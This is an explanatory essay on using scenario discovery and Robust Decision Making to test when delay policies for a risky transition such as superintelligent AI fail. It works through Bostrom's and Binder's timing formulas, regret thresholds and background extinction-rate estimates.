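# Scenario discovery for finding where strategies of delaying a risky transition fail

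## The timing problem and the idea of mapping failures

Scenario discovery is a policy analysis technique for finding the conditions under which a plan fails. An analyst runs the plan through a computer model many times, each time with different assumptions, and then looks for a short description of the cases in which it fails. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the technique for problems such as water supply and climate policy, where people must act long before anyone can forecast well.

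Suppose a civilisation can make a transition, a one-off step that could lead to a much better or safer state but could also be catastrophic. Most writers on the subject have in mind superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, though a large geoengineering project could pose the same problem. The transition becomes safer as people study it, which is a reason to delay it. But waiting has its own dangers, some of which could destroy everything the transition might have secured. A delay policy is a rule for choosing when to make the transition, such as a fixed wait of ten years or a rule that responds to test results.

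The best date for a risky transition depends heavily on the size of its dangers and benefits, which nobody knows exactly. If exact figures were available, a little calculus would give the date. In scenario discovery, the analyst instead takes a proposed delay policy as given and looks for the conditions under which it would turn out badly.

### Risk from waiting and risk from the step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk is the danger of remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it builds up over time. For example, a planet with no defence against asteroids is more likely to be hit in two centuries than in one. Step risk is the danger of leaving that condition, and it arises when the step happens, however long the wait before it.

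Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to the pace of AI development. In that paper, state hazard accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and step hazard accrues for every unit of capability that developers add, however fast they add it. A slower pace therefore adds months of state hazard without reducing step hazard. A complete pause stops step hazard from accruing while it lasts, but state hazard continues to accrue.

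Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares choosing when to develop superintelligence to choosing when to have heart bypass surgery. For a patient with advanced coronary artery disease, waiting carries a small risk of death each day, which accumulates, while the operation carries a much larger risk all at once but offers many healthy years if it succeeds. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, so the patient might do well to wait, though not indefinitely. Bostrom uses this comparison to answer writers who liken developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, a game that a player can safely decline.

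The analogy leaves open whose survival counts, so two people could agree on every fact about wars, pandemics and ageing and still put very different figures into the same formula. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people now alive and sets future generations aside. His risk of waiting is therefore ordinary mortality. He assumes a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, which corresponds to a death rate of 1/40, or 0.025, a year. Someone who cares about whether humanity survives would count only the events that could end it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes of that kind occur at a rate below one in 870,000 a year. Human-made dangers add to that rate and are much harder to estimate.

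### The chance of success after a wait

The background hazard, h, is the yearly rate of losing everything at stake while waiting, from causes other than the transition. If h stays constant, the chance of avoiding this loss for T years is e^(-hT). Over a century, that chance is about 90% if h = 0.001 and 8% if h = 0.025.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the general version, in which the hazard varies over time and the exponent is the whole area under the hazard curve. Unless the hazard falls towards zero fast enough to keep that area finite, the chance of surviving for ever is zero. Under a constant hazard, then, a civilisation that never makes the transition eventually loses everything. If reaching the better state is all that counts, attempting the transition with any chance of success is better than never attempting it.

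Next, write q for the transition risk, the probability that a transition at a given moment ends in catastrophe, and q0 for its value today. Waiting lowers it at a yearly rate r, the risk-reduction rate, so that after T years q = q0 e^(-rT). At r = 0.1 the risk halves about every seven years. Success requires getting through the wait and then getting through the step, so the two chances multiply:

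P(T) = e^(-hT) (1 - q0 e^(-rT))

How long a wait makes P as large as possible? A little more waiting lowers the transition risk, at the rate rq. It also exposes to the background hazard a transition that would have succeeded, and that costs h(1 - q). In symbols, the slope of P is

P'(T) = e^(-hT) (rq - h(1 - q))

which is positive as long as q is larger than h/(h + r). Since q only ever falls, the slope changes sign at most once. The rule is to wait while the transition risk exceeds h/(h + r) and to proceed once it has fallen to that level, or at once if it starts there. Bostrom credits this minimal timing model to Binder (2021), and Gan traces a more elaborate condition back to the same work.

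Under Binder's rule, the transition risk one should finally accept depends only on h and r. A higher risk today, q0, lengthens the wait but does not change the acceptable risk. The acceptable risk is very sensitive to h. With r = 0.1, the rule is to proceed at a transition risk of 1% if h = 0.001, and at 20% if h = 0.025. If the risk today is 50%, the corresponding waits are 39 years and 9 years.

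Suppose a planner believes in the lower hazard and waits 39 years, but the hazard is really 0.025. The chance of success is then 37%, compared with 50% for an immediate transition and 64% for the right wait. The planner followed the correct rule with a wrong input and did worse than by not waiting at all. The opposite error does less harm here. Waiting nine years when the hazard is low gives a 79% chance of success, when 95% was possible.

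The case for delay depends entirely on the other rate, r. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model of risky technology by the economist Charles Jones, in which each new experiment has a fixed chance of disaster whenever it takes place. Delaying an experiment therefore doesn't change its danger. This corresponds to r = 0, which raises the threshold h/(h + r) to 100% and makes every year of waiting a pure loss. Anyone who argues for delay has to believe that waiting will make the technology safer, and have at least a rough view of how much.

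### Counting the years before and after

Binder's rule depends only on the chance of success, so it gives no weight to the years people live through while they wait. To include those years, one has to specify how good the world after the transition would be compared with the present one.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch carries a catastrophe risk of x, it raises life expectancy when (1 - x) times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumption about medicine. If medicine raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be one third.

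For the timing question, let V be the post-transition value: the worth of a successful transition, counted in years of pre-transition life. The expected value of a wait of T years is then

E(T) = (1 - e^(-hT))/h + P(T) V

The first term is the expected number of years before the transition, allowing for the chance that a background catastrophe cuts them short. The second is the chance of success times what success is worth. The slope of E is zero when the transition risk has fallen to (h - 1/V)/(h + r), and solving for the date gives the expression in Bostrom's appendix, in the present notation:

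t* = (1/r) ln( q0 (h + r) / (h - 1/V) )

If the quantity inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best date for the transition is today. If h is no larger than 1/V, the civilisation should never make the transition, because life as it is, dangers included, is worth at least as much as a certain success.

When V is very large, 1/V is close to zero and the rule reduces to Binder's. With Bostrom's own figures, h = 0.025 and V = 1,400, the 1/V term lowers the acceptable risk only from 20% to 19.4%. At h = 0.001, the same V lowers it from 1% to below 0.3% and, if the risk starts at 50%, lengthens the wait from 39 years to 52. At this h, the transition should never happen if V is below 1,000. The post-transition value can therefore be nearly irrelevant or decisive depending on the other parameters, and an analyst who varied the unknowns one at a time around Bostrom's figures would wrongly conclude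 that it hardly matters.

The risk-reduction rate behaves oddly too. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. With fast progress the danger is soon gone and there is little left to wait for. With slow progress waiting buys almost nothing, and the background deaths go on. Long waits belong to the range in between. The formula gives the following dates for a starting risk of 50%, with h = 0.025 and V = 1,400:

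| Risk-reduction rate r | Best wait | Transition risk at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 50% |
| 0.03 | 4.1 years | 44% |
| 0.08 | 9.6 years | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 years | 5% |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 1% |

A wait of between four and five years is about right both for a world in which safety research is feeble and for one in which it goes very well. The resulting risks at launch are nothing alike. A planner who learned only that r was "low" or "high" would not know which way to adjust the date without a good idea of how low or how high. (There is also a corner case, with an extreme starting risk and next to no progress, in which Bostrom's calculation favours never launching.)

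Bostrom shows the pattern on a chart whose axes are the initial risk and the rate of safety progress. Each line on it, called an iso-delay contour, joins the points that share a best delay. Someone who knows both values can read the best delay from the chart. The chart does not help to evaluate a proposed date when those values are in dispute. That requires holding the policy fixed and varying the assumptions about the world, as with the 39-year wait above, and marking where the result misses a stated standard. The marked regions make up a failure map.

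The best date depends on values as well as facts. In Bostrom's calculations, a 3% yearly discount on future life lengthens the best waits. A better quality of life after the transition shortens them, and if the improvement is large enough, the effect of discounting reverses, because impatient people then want the better life sooner. Aversion to gambling with one's remaining years lengthens the waits again. He then models several phases of safety progress and safety tests, replacing the single date with a policy that responds to evidence. He also concedes that all of these models assume somebody can set the timing, when in fact no one has full control and a badly run pause could do harm. This limits what any calculation of this type can justify, including a failure map.

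### Deep uncertainty

A doctor who knows that an operation kills 3% of patients can reason from that probability. The timing problem is harder because it involves deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) gives the standard definition, in which uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces relate to one another, what probabilities to put on the key quantities, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough.

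The timing problem has all of them. The relations are uncertain because the formula for P(T) assumes a constant background hazard and a smoothly falling transition risk, and either assumption could be wrong. Bostrom himself points out that systems just short of superintelligence might raise the background hazard, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and that a breakthrough against ageing would lower it. Different ways of valuing outcomes, such as the person-affecting view and a concern for all future generations, can also lead to very different waiting times.

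The evidence on probabilities mostly shows disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasts about human-level AI, reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Differing definitions explain some of the apparent dispute, but much of it remains when the definitions are held fixed. The forecasts can also change quickly. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two rounds held a year apart. These forecasts concern when AI will arrive, so they bear only indirectly on h, q0 or r. The evidence on r is probably worse, because r is roughly the productivity of safety research in units of hazard,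 and Gan remarks that nobody has measured this.

Anyone who picks a date is acting as if some probabilities were right, so it would be more honest to state them, average over the possibilities and choose the date with the best expected result. This is hard to fault as advice to one person with settled beliefs, but the answer depends heavily on those beliefs. The earlier example had two possible worlds, h = 0.001 and h = 0.025, with r = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%. At even odds between them, the wait with the highest average chance of success is between 16 and 17 years. At nine to one in favour of the safer world, it is between 31 and 32 years. Averaging doesn't help people who disagree about the odds, and the single date it produces hides how the policy fares in each world. One could instead start from a proposed wait and use the same two worlds to show each party what it would have to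 believe for that wait to be acceptable.

### Running a model without believing it

This analysis relies heavily on a formula that no one can test. The defence of using it anyway goes back to Steven Bankes, then a researcher at RAND. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) tells a cautionary tale about military planners who commission a combat simulation to decide which weapons to buy. They include every detail that might affect a battle. The program grows to several million lines, needs a supercomputer, and takes so long to set up that the staff can try only a few cases. Then someone finds that a small change in one input greatly changes the outcome. Criticism grows, the project collapses, and work begins on a replacement.

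Bankes argues that the planners confused two uses of a model. An engineer can check a model of a bridge against real bridges before relying on its predictions, but most models of policy problems can't be checked this way. He proposes treating each run of an unvalidated model as a computational experiment that shows the consequences of a set of assumptions, rather than as a forecast of events. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, published a year later in *Operations Research* (1993), gives a fuller account and distinguishes this exploratory modelling from the use of models to combine existing knowledge and make predictions.

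An exploratory model is better small, because the analyst needs to run it many times and understand the results. The formulas above are simple enough that a computer can evaluate P(T) for a million combinations of h, r and q0 in seconds. The results don't show which combination is the real one, but they may show, for example, that a certain wait does badly whenever the background hazard is above some level, for every plausible value of the other parameters. This is worth knowing even if nobody can say how likely such a hazard is. Bankes insists that the raw output of such a model has no meaning for policy by itself. Its relevance to policy depends on the argument the analyst builds with it, which people can contest on grounds outside the model.

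### The cycle of Robust Decision Making

Lempert and colleagues turned exploratory modelling into a procedure now called Robust Decision Making (RDM), which has four elements. The analyst considers hundreds to millions of scenarios. The aim is a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across those scenarios, rather than the best strategy for a single forecast. Robustness comes mainly from adaptation, so the strategy should change as information arrives. People work interactively with the computer, proposing strategies that it tests against the whole set of scenarios.

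The first step is to divide the problem into four parts, which Lempert and colleagues label X, L, R and M. X stands for the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, which here are the background hazard, today's transition risk, the risk-reduction rate and the post-transition value. L stands for the levers, here the delay policy. R stands for the relationships that connect them, such as the formulas for P(T) and E(T), and M stands for the measures of success. A future is one full set of values for the uncertain parameters under a given set of relationships. The model computes how a policy turns out in that future.

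In outline, the cycle then runs as follows.

1. The parties agree on the four ingredients and on one or more policies to test. They need not agree on any probabilities.
2. The analyst runs each policy through the model in many futures and stores the results.
3. The analyst finds the futures in which a policy fails and looks for a few simple conditions that pick them out. This step is scenario discovery, usually with an algorithm such as PRIM, which finds box-shaped regions rich in failures.
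4. The parties compare the policies in the light of those regions and consider how likely each region would have to be before it changed their choice.
5. They revise the policy, often by adding a signpost, an observable sign that triggers a change of course, and test the new version in the same way.

In decision analysis, analysts usually settle how likely each future is, then calculate which policy is best. RDM reverses this order, leaving likelihoods until the analysis has shown which ones matter. In the two-world example, a party to the dispute would first learn that the 39-year wait fails when the background hazard is high, and only then have to consider how likely a high hazard is. They would not have to supply a complete set of probabilities at the start.

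Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They began with fixed near-term strategies, such as "Stay the Course" and "Crash Effort", and found none of them robust. They then tried strategies with milestones, examined the worst case for one of these, and developed a variant called "Safety Valve". Finally, they searched for the futures in which Safety Valve itself did worst, to identify the remaining risks. Waiting a fixed number of years is as rigid as their first strategies, and it would not be surprising if it failed in the same way. But unlike sustainable development, which offers many chances to correct course over a century, a civilisation's transition happens only once, so adaptation can help only beforehand.

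### How far anyone has applied this to the transition

Max Reddel's two-article series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* introduces the family of methods to which RDM belongs, and its second article, *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), argues for using them on AI policy. Reddel proposes building an agent-based model, a simulation in which developers, regulators and the public each follow their own rules, then searching by computer for promising combinations of policies and testing them again over tens of thousands of scenarios. One of the article's two examples is existential risk, with possibilities ranging from the rapid, unregulated arrival of superintelligence to careful international cooperation. The article is an outline of a research programme. Reddel describes it as very rough, and it contains no results.

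Others have since proposed open software or a consultancy to build such models for think tanks working on AI. Policy researchers have also begun to mention the method by name. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM as one way for governments to choose which emergency capabilities to pay for, since they cannot afford them all, and proposes that they revisit the choice whenever conditions reach predefined signposts. However, the paper is about how to prepare for an AI crisis, not when to make a dangerous transition.

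Gan's paper comes closest to a failure analysis of timing. Gan derives bounds on how productive safety research must be to satisfy both a cap on danger and a limit on delay, which show in which worlds the two can't both be met. The bounds come from algebra on a model with its own structure, without the sampling and searching used in RDM.

No published study appears to have run a delay policy for this kind of transition through the whole cycle and reported where it fails, so the small worked examples in the following sections are new. They use the formulas above, with parameter values chosen to illustrate the method, not to estimate the real hazards.

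## Choosing the policy to test and defining its failure

Before any modelling, analysts choose which delay policy to test and what result would count as its failure. Neither choice is technical. The same ten-year wait, run through the same four futures, can fail in all of them, some of them or none, depending on how failure is defined.

### Three kinds of delay policy

"Wait until it is safe enough" is too vague to test in a model. A testable policy must determine a launch date in every future, including those its supporters prefer not to consider.

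A fixed wait does this most simply: launch after T years, whatever happens. People can write such a rule into a treaty and check whether anyone has broken it. But the launch date doesn't change with what they learn during the wait, and someone has to define when the T years begin. Bostrom separates the years before the dangerous system exists from a deliberate pause once it does. He expects safety work to go fastest at the beginning of that pause, when researchers can first study the system itself. Waiting ten years from today is therefore a different policy from waiting ten years once the system exists. The formula for P(T) does not include these phases. It assumes that a launch is possible today and counts T from today.

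Another kind of policy is to wait until the transition risk falls below a set level. With a starting risk of 50% and a ceiling of 10%, the launch comes after 8 years if r = 0.2, after 54 years if r = 0.03, and never if safety work achieves nothing. The rule adjusts to the speed of safety progress, which nobody has to know beforehand, but not to the background hazard. If h = 0.04, the chance of surviving the 54-year wait is 12%.

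A ceiling also requires someone to measure the risk. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe. A series of these tests can identify a clearly terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A planner with a 10% ceiling would often launch a system whose risk exceeds it without knowing.

The remaining kind of policy is to wait until the risk falls to the ceiling, but to launch by a latest date regardless. This limits exposure to background hazard but sometimes forces a launch that the ceiling was meant to prevent. With a latest date of 20 years and r = 0.03, the risk of a launch on that date is 27%.

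One reason to accept a latest date is that people tend to extend delays repeatedly. Bostrom describes how they might think "not today" when the date arrives, and think it again at each new date, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. Even without such reluctance, if the people in charge are always healthy and have decades to live, a few more decades of waiting may suit each generation in turn. A latest date guards against this only if people keep to it, and they could postpone it in the same way.

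A real pause may not follow its written rule, so an analyst who tests a ten-year pause when the likely result is eight months or a permanent ban is testing the wrong policy. Bostrom's examples include a leading developer that spends its lead on extra precautions. That pause ends, at the latest, when a competitor catches up, which at present might take a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it can also outlive its purpose. An international ban might become permanent.

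### Four futures for a ten-year wait

A fixed wait of ten years is the easiest policy to work through by hand. The four futures below all start with a transition risk of 50% and have a post-transition value so large that only the chance of success matters.

| Future | h | r | Chance of success after ten years | Best achievable chance | Wait that achieves it | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
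| A | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.623 | 0.883 | 91 years | 0.260 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.422 | 0.500 | none | 0.078 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.738 | 0.767 | 17 years | 0.028 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.923 | 0.972 | 23 years | 0.049 |

The regrets come from unrounded figures. Future A is a quiet world with slow safety research. Future B has equally slow research but is much more dangerous. Binder's rule in Future B is to proceed at any transition risk below 57%, and the risk starts at 50%, so it is best not to wait. Future C has moderate danger and a moderate pace of research, and Future D is a quiet world with fast research.

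A policy fails here if its chance of avoiding catastrophe is too low, whether or not catastrophe occurs. The ten-year wait can therefore fail in a future where the civilisation survives by luck, and pass in one that ends in catastrophe.

### Missing an absolute target

The simplest way to define failure is to set a target that the policy must meet. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines vulnerable cases as combinations of uncertain inputs for which a policy falls short of its performance requirements. Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, likewise treats a plan as failing in any future where it misses its goals.

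If the requirement is a 70% chance of success, the ten-year wait fails in A and B. A longer wait would have met the target in A, but nothing would have met it in B, where the best achievable chance is 50%. If the requirement rises to 90%, the ten-year wait fails in A, B and C, and no other wait could have met the target in any of them, so an analyst who tried to repair the policy because of that result would be wasting effort.

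A fairly simple precaution is to compute the best possible result in each future first. *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) does this for a forestry plan with 36 objectives and 1,000 scenarios, which requires 36,000 separate optimisations. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable level for each objective. In at least one scenario, even a plan made solely to meet one period's demand for spruce would fall slightly short. For the timing problem, the same check takes a line of algebra per future, and the analyst can then separately mark the futures in which even the best possible result is a failure.

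Unlike a comparison, an absolute target shows that B is a terrible world to be in, whether or not anyone delays the transition.

### Doing worse than launching at once

A policy might instead have to beat some baseline. The obvious one is launching at once, since the burden of proof arguably falls on those who want to wait. Launching at once gives a 50% chance in all four futures. The ten-year wait does better in A, C and D, so it fails only in B.

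By this standard, launching at once can never fail, because it can't do worse than itself. It can still be a poor policy, and its regret is above 0.25 in three of the four futures. If the ten-year wait is the baseline instead, the wait can never fail, and launching at once fails in futures A, C and D. Whichever policy is chosen as the baseline is therefore exempt from the test.

The standard also passes any policy that improves a little on a poor baseline. In future A, the ten-year wait passes because it raises the chance of success from 50% to 62%, although 88% was achievable.

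McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, note that some measures of robustness compare an option with a baseline rather than with the best alternative. A baseline makes sense if it is what would happen by default and an official wants to know whether intervening could make things worse. Launching at once doesn't fit that description very well, since Bostrom himself says that nobody is yet able to launch the full system.

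### Exceeding a maximum regret

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available in the same future. It has a long history in RDM. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of the two. They used a computer search to pick out 1,611 plausible combinations of the model's parameters, then calculated each policy's regret under each combination. They wanted to find a policy whose regret stayed low across the whole set.

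With a regret limit of 0.05, the ten-year wait fails in both A and B. In A it is too short. It lowers the transition risk only from 50% to 37%, and the background hazard is so low that waiting another 81 years would have been worthwhile. In B the wait is too long, because it lowers the transition risk by the same amount but carries a 33% chance of losing everything before the launch. Comparing the wait with launching at once reveals the failure in B but not the one in A, where the regret is more than three times as large.

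The main reason to judge a delay policy by regret is that regret counts both kinds of error, delaying too long and not delaying long enough. But regret has its own biases.

The most obvious drawback of using regret is that a policy can have low regret in a world where every policy does badly. In B, launching at once has no regret but still ends in catastrophe half the time. A map of regrets alone would not show this, which is a reason to keep the absolute figures beside it.

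Regret also depends on which policies are available for comparison. The best wait in future A is 91 years, which is probably longer than any institution could hold off. If no pause could last more than 12 years, the best achievable chance in A would be 0.643 instead of 0.883. The ten-year wait would then have a regret of only 0.02 and would pass comfortably. The analyst therefore has to state which policies count as available, because people who disagree about how long a pause could last will also disagree about where a ten-year wait fails.

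Finally, a shortfall can be measured by the ratio between two chances of losing everything, as well as by the difference. Future D narrowly passes with a regret of 0.049, but the ten-year wait leaves a 7.7% chance of losing everything when 2.8% was possible, nearly three times as much. By that ratio, D looks almost as bad as A, and B looks nearly harmless. The difference suits someone who wants to maximise the chance of success, because a given change in probability is worth the same to them whatever the starting probability. Someone mainly concerned with avoidable danger might well prefer the ratio.

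An analyst can also impose two tests together, as Gan does with a cap on danger and a limit on delay.

### How the value of success changes the verdict

So far V has been so large that the years before the transition don't affect the result. A smaller V can change whether the ten-year wait fails in future B.

Launching at once in B is worth half of V. The ten-year wait brings an expected 8.2 years of life before the launch and then a 0.422 chance of V. The wait is worse than launching at once if

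0.5 V > 8.2 + 0.422 V

which is true only if V exceeds about 106 years. Take Bostrom's modest case, in which medicine after the transition raises life expectancy to just 60 years. Launching at once is then worth 30 years and waiting is worth about 33.6, so the wait passes. With his main figure of 1,400 years, launching at once is worth 700 and waiting about 599. Two people who agree about every hazard in future B can thus disagree about whether the policy fails there, because one of them expects more from success.

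The effect fades as V grows. With r at 0.03, the ten-year wait does worse than launching at once when the background hazard exceeds 0.059 a year if V is 50 years, 0.041 if V is 100, 0.032 if V is 200, and 0.027 if V is 500. This threshold never drops below 0.023, however large V becomes, so increasing V beyond several hundred years hardly changes it. Bostrom finds the same saturation when he varies the quality of life after the transition. If that life is 1,000 or 10,000 times better than the present one, the best dates differ little from those for a modest improvement, because the main concern is already to reach that life at all.

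This holds for the comparison with launching at once, in futures where the background hazard is substantial. V still matters in a world with little background hazard, such as future A, where lowering V from a very large value to 1,400 lengthens the best wait from 91 years to 133. A ten-year wait is too short in either case, but the size of its regret depends on which value is right.

### Who sets the threshold

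In water planning, thresholds often come from people who already have duties to meet. *Upper Colorado River Basin 20th century droughts under 21st century warming* (Woodhouse, 2021) assessed, in collaboration with people from the river's management community, how warming affects two measures of water delivery that matter to its managers. River flows crossed the thresholds relatively rarely at 1°C of warming and much more often beyond it. In the forestry study, the decision-maker chose the minimum levels.

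Sometimes analysts have no such basis for defining failure. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, studied a standard hypothetical problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year. They classed a scenario as troublesome if every outcome was worse than its median across all scenarios. They say they do not propose this as a general rule, and it would work poorly for a delay policy. With a single outcome, such as the chance of success, half of all futures would fail by construction, however good the policy was. Adding some very dangerous futures to the sample would lower the median and turn some earlier failures into passes.

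No authority has a comparable duty for a civilisation's transition, and it is not obvious whose standard should count. On the person-affecting view, even the hazard differs between people. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they are less likely to survive the wait. With r = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, a ten-year wait gives a person whose yearly risk of death is 1% a 74% chance of living to see a successful transition, and a person whose yearly risk is 10% a 30% chance. Launching at once would give both of them 50%. In the same world and by the same standard, the policy fails the second person but not the first, and an analysis that used a single average hazard would not show this.

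### The objection that the threshold decides the result

A sceptic can fairly object that these choices give the analyst too much power. The ten-year wait never fails if the regret limit is 0.3, but fails in every scenario if the limit is 0.02. An analyst who wanted a particular answer could choose the limit after seeing the results.

The literature on robustness gives the sceptic plenty of support. McPhail and colleagues conclude that a common measure, the share of futures in which a policy meets a threshold, can express anything from very low to very high risk aversion, depending on the threshold the user selects. They also report that *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) compared two regret-based measures with two threshold-based ones, and that the choice of measure could significantly affect which option ranked first. *Towards a Theory of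 Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) gives a small example from electricity supply. Each of three grid designs removes one danger: a likely but moderate failure, a rare catastrophe, or something in between. The best design depends on how one measures vulnerability.

A more philosophical version of the complaint is that there should be no threshold at all. If less regret is always better, it seems arbitrary to accept 0.049 and call 0.051 a failure. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this objection to the advice to choose whichever policy is good enough in the most futures. They ask why one should not look for the best policy instead, taking robustness into account. They think a defence may be available by analogy with approval voting, in which voters mark each candidate as acceptable or not and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In the analogy, futures are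 the voters and policies are the candidates. Even if that analogy fails, a threshold is easier to justify in a failure map than in a rule for choosing policies, because the map only uses it to pick out cases for people to examine, and nobody has to believe that a future that barely meets it is fine.

The practical response is to redraw the map at several thresholds. Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues (2020) did this in *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests* for the part of the Upper Colorado basin that lies within the state of Colorado. They varied 14 uncertain factors, including drought persistence, irrigation demand and the continued operation of an old power plant with a very senior water right, to create 1,000 states of the world. In each, they simulated ten 105-year river-flow records. They then tried many definitions of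 an unacceptable shortage for the hundreds of water users in the model, varying the shortage's size and frequency.

Both a user's apparent robustness and the factors that explained the failures depended heavily on the definition of failure. Moving the threshold could therefore change which factors a user should worry about, as well as how much to worry.

The four futures reproduce this in miniature:

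| Regret limit | Futures in which the ten-year wait fails |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.04 | A, B, D |
| 0.05 | A, B |
| 0.10 | A |
| 0.30 | none |

With a limit of 0.10, the only failure is a launch that comes too soon, which suggests that ten years is too short a wait. With a limit of 0.05, future B also counts as a failure because the launch comes too late, so simply lengthening the wait no longer looks like a fix. An analyst who reported only one of these limits would influence the next step of the analysis without anyone noticing.

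Someone who would tolerate a regret of 0.2 and someone who would tolerate only 0.05 can agree that the policy fails in A. They would disagree only about B, where they would have to argue about whether losing eight percentage points in the chance of success is serious. Rerunning the map at different thresholds does not settle that argument. It also does not test the choice between regret, a baseline and an absolute target, so the map needs to be rerun with each of those too. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five robustness measures on European energy policy and likewise recommends using several, since each emphasises a different aspect of what makes a policy robust.

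## Setting parameter ranges and generating the futures

Four hand-picked futures are enough to show that a ten-year wait can fail, but finding where the failures begin and end takes hundreds or thousands. A computer generates these futures by drawing a value for each unknown from a range that the analyst chooses. If a range is too narrow, the analysis can miss a whole class of failures.

### Two meanings of background hazard

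The value of h depends on whose survival counts. If the concern is humanity as a whole, h is the yearly rate of extinction or of collapse without recovery. Binder illustrated the timing rule with a value of 0.001. On the person-affecting view, h is the death rate of people now alive, which Bostrom sets at 0.025. He also tries values as low as 1/1,400 (about 0.0007), in case medicine nearly abolishes ageing before the transition, and as high as 0.05, in case the world becomes twice as deadly.

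An analyst can draw a map without settling this moral question, because both views use the same formula for P(T) and fit on a single axis, h. The survival view is towards the low end and the person-affecting view towards the high end. A government that mainly feared losing a war might choose an h between them, perhaps 0.01. Varying h alone works cleanly only when the post-transition value, V, is very large. With a smaller V, the analyst has to change V along with h, because the two views also value success differently.

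The rate of 0.025 seems too high for short waits, because a constant rate spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people die late in life. Bostrom mentions that 170,000 people die every day, which is just under 0.8% of 8 billion people a year. At that rate, about 8% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait, or somewhat more as they age, whereas a constant rate of 0.025 implies 22%. For short waits, someone who takes the person-affecting view could reasonably use 0.008 instead.

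### Extinction from causes other than AI

Data constrain only the natural part of the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If natural causes carried an extinction risk of one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. A less cautious reading of the same record puts it below one in 87,000. Survivorship bias could distort these bounds, since an extinct species cannot examine its own record, but in the paper's simplest model of this bias they change by less than a factor of two.

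Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can offer no such guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological war. Estimates of those risks are judgements. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews them in *Extinction of the human species* and explains that robust probabilities are unattainable because the events are extremely rare or unprecedented and several dangers may interact. In the best-known estimate, from 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, including one in ten from AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Ord meant these figures to be right only to an order of magnitude, and critics consider some of them too high. Specialists surveyed in 2008 put the chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes, at 19%.

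More recent forecasts are lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the results of a 2022 tournament of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

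An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the forecasting site Metaculus was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. The paper repeats a warning that such forecasts probably lean towards optimism, because the points forecasters earn won't matter if everyone dies. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists Metaculus forecasts for separate causes from September 2023, and those for causes other than AI add up to only 0.27%.

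To turn these forecasts into values of h, one can take out the AI share and spread the rest evenly over the years:

| Forecast | Risk from causes other than AI | Implied h |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, separate causes, 2023 | 0.27% by 2100 | 0.00004 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | about 0.6% by 2100 | 0.00008 |
| Metaculus, overall question, 2026 | about 2% by 2100 | 0.0003 |
| Experts, 2022 | about 3% by 2100 | 0.0004 |
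| Ord, 2020 | about 7% in a century | 0.0007 |

The conversion is rough because subtracting medians is not exact and Ord includes some outcomes short of extinction. Even so, the highest value is nearly twenty times the lowest, and all of them are below Binder's 0.001.

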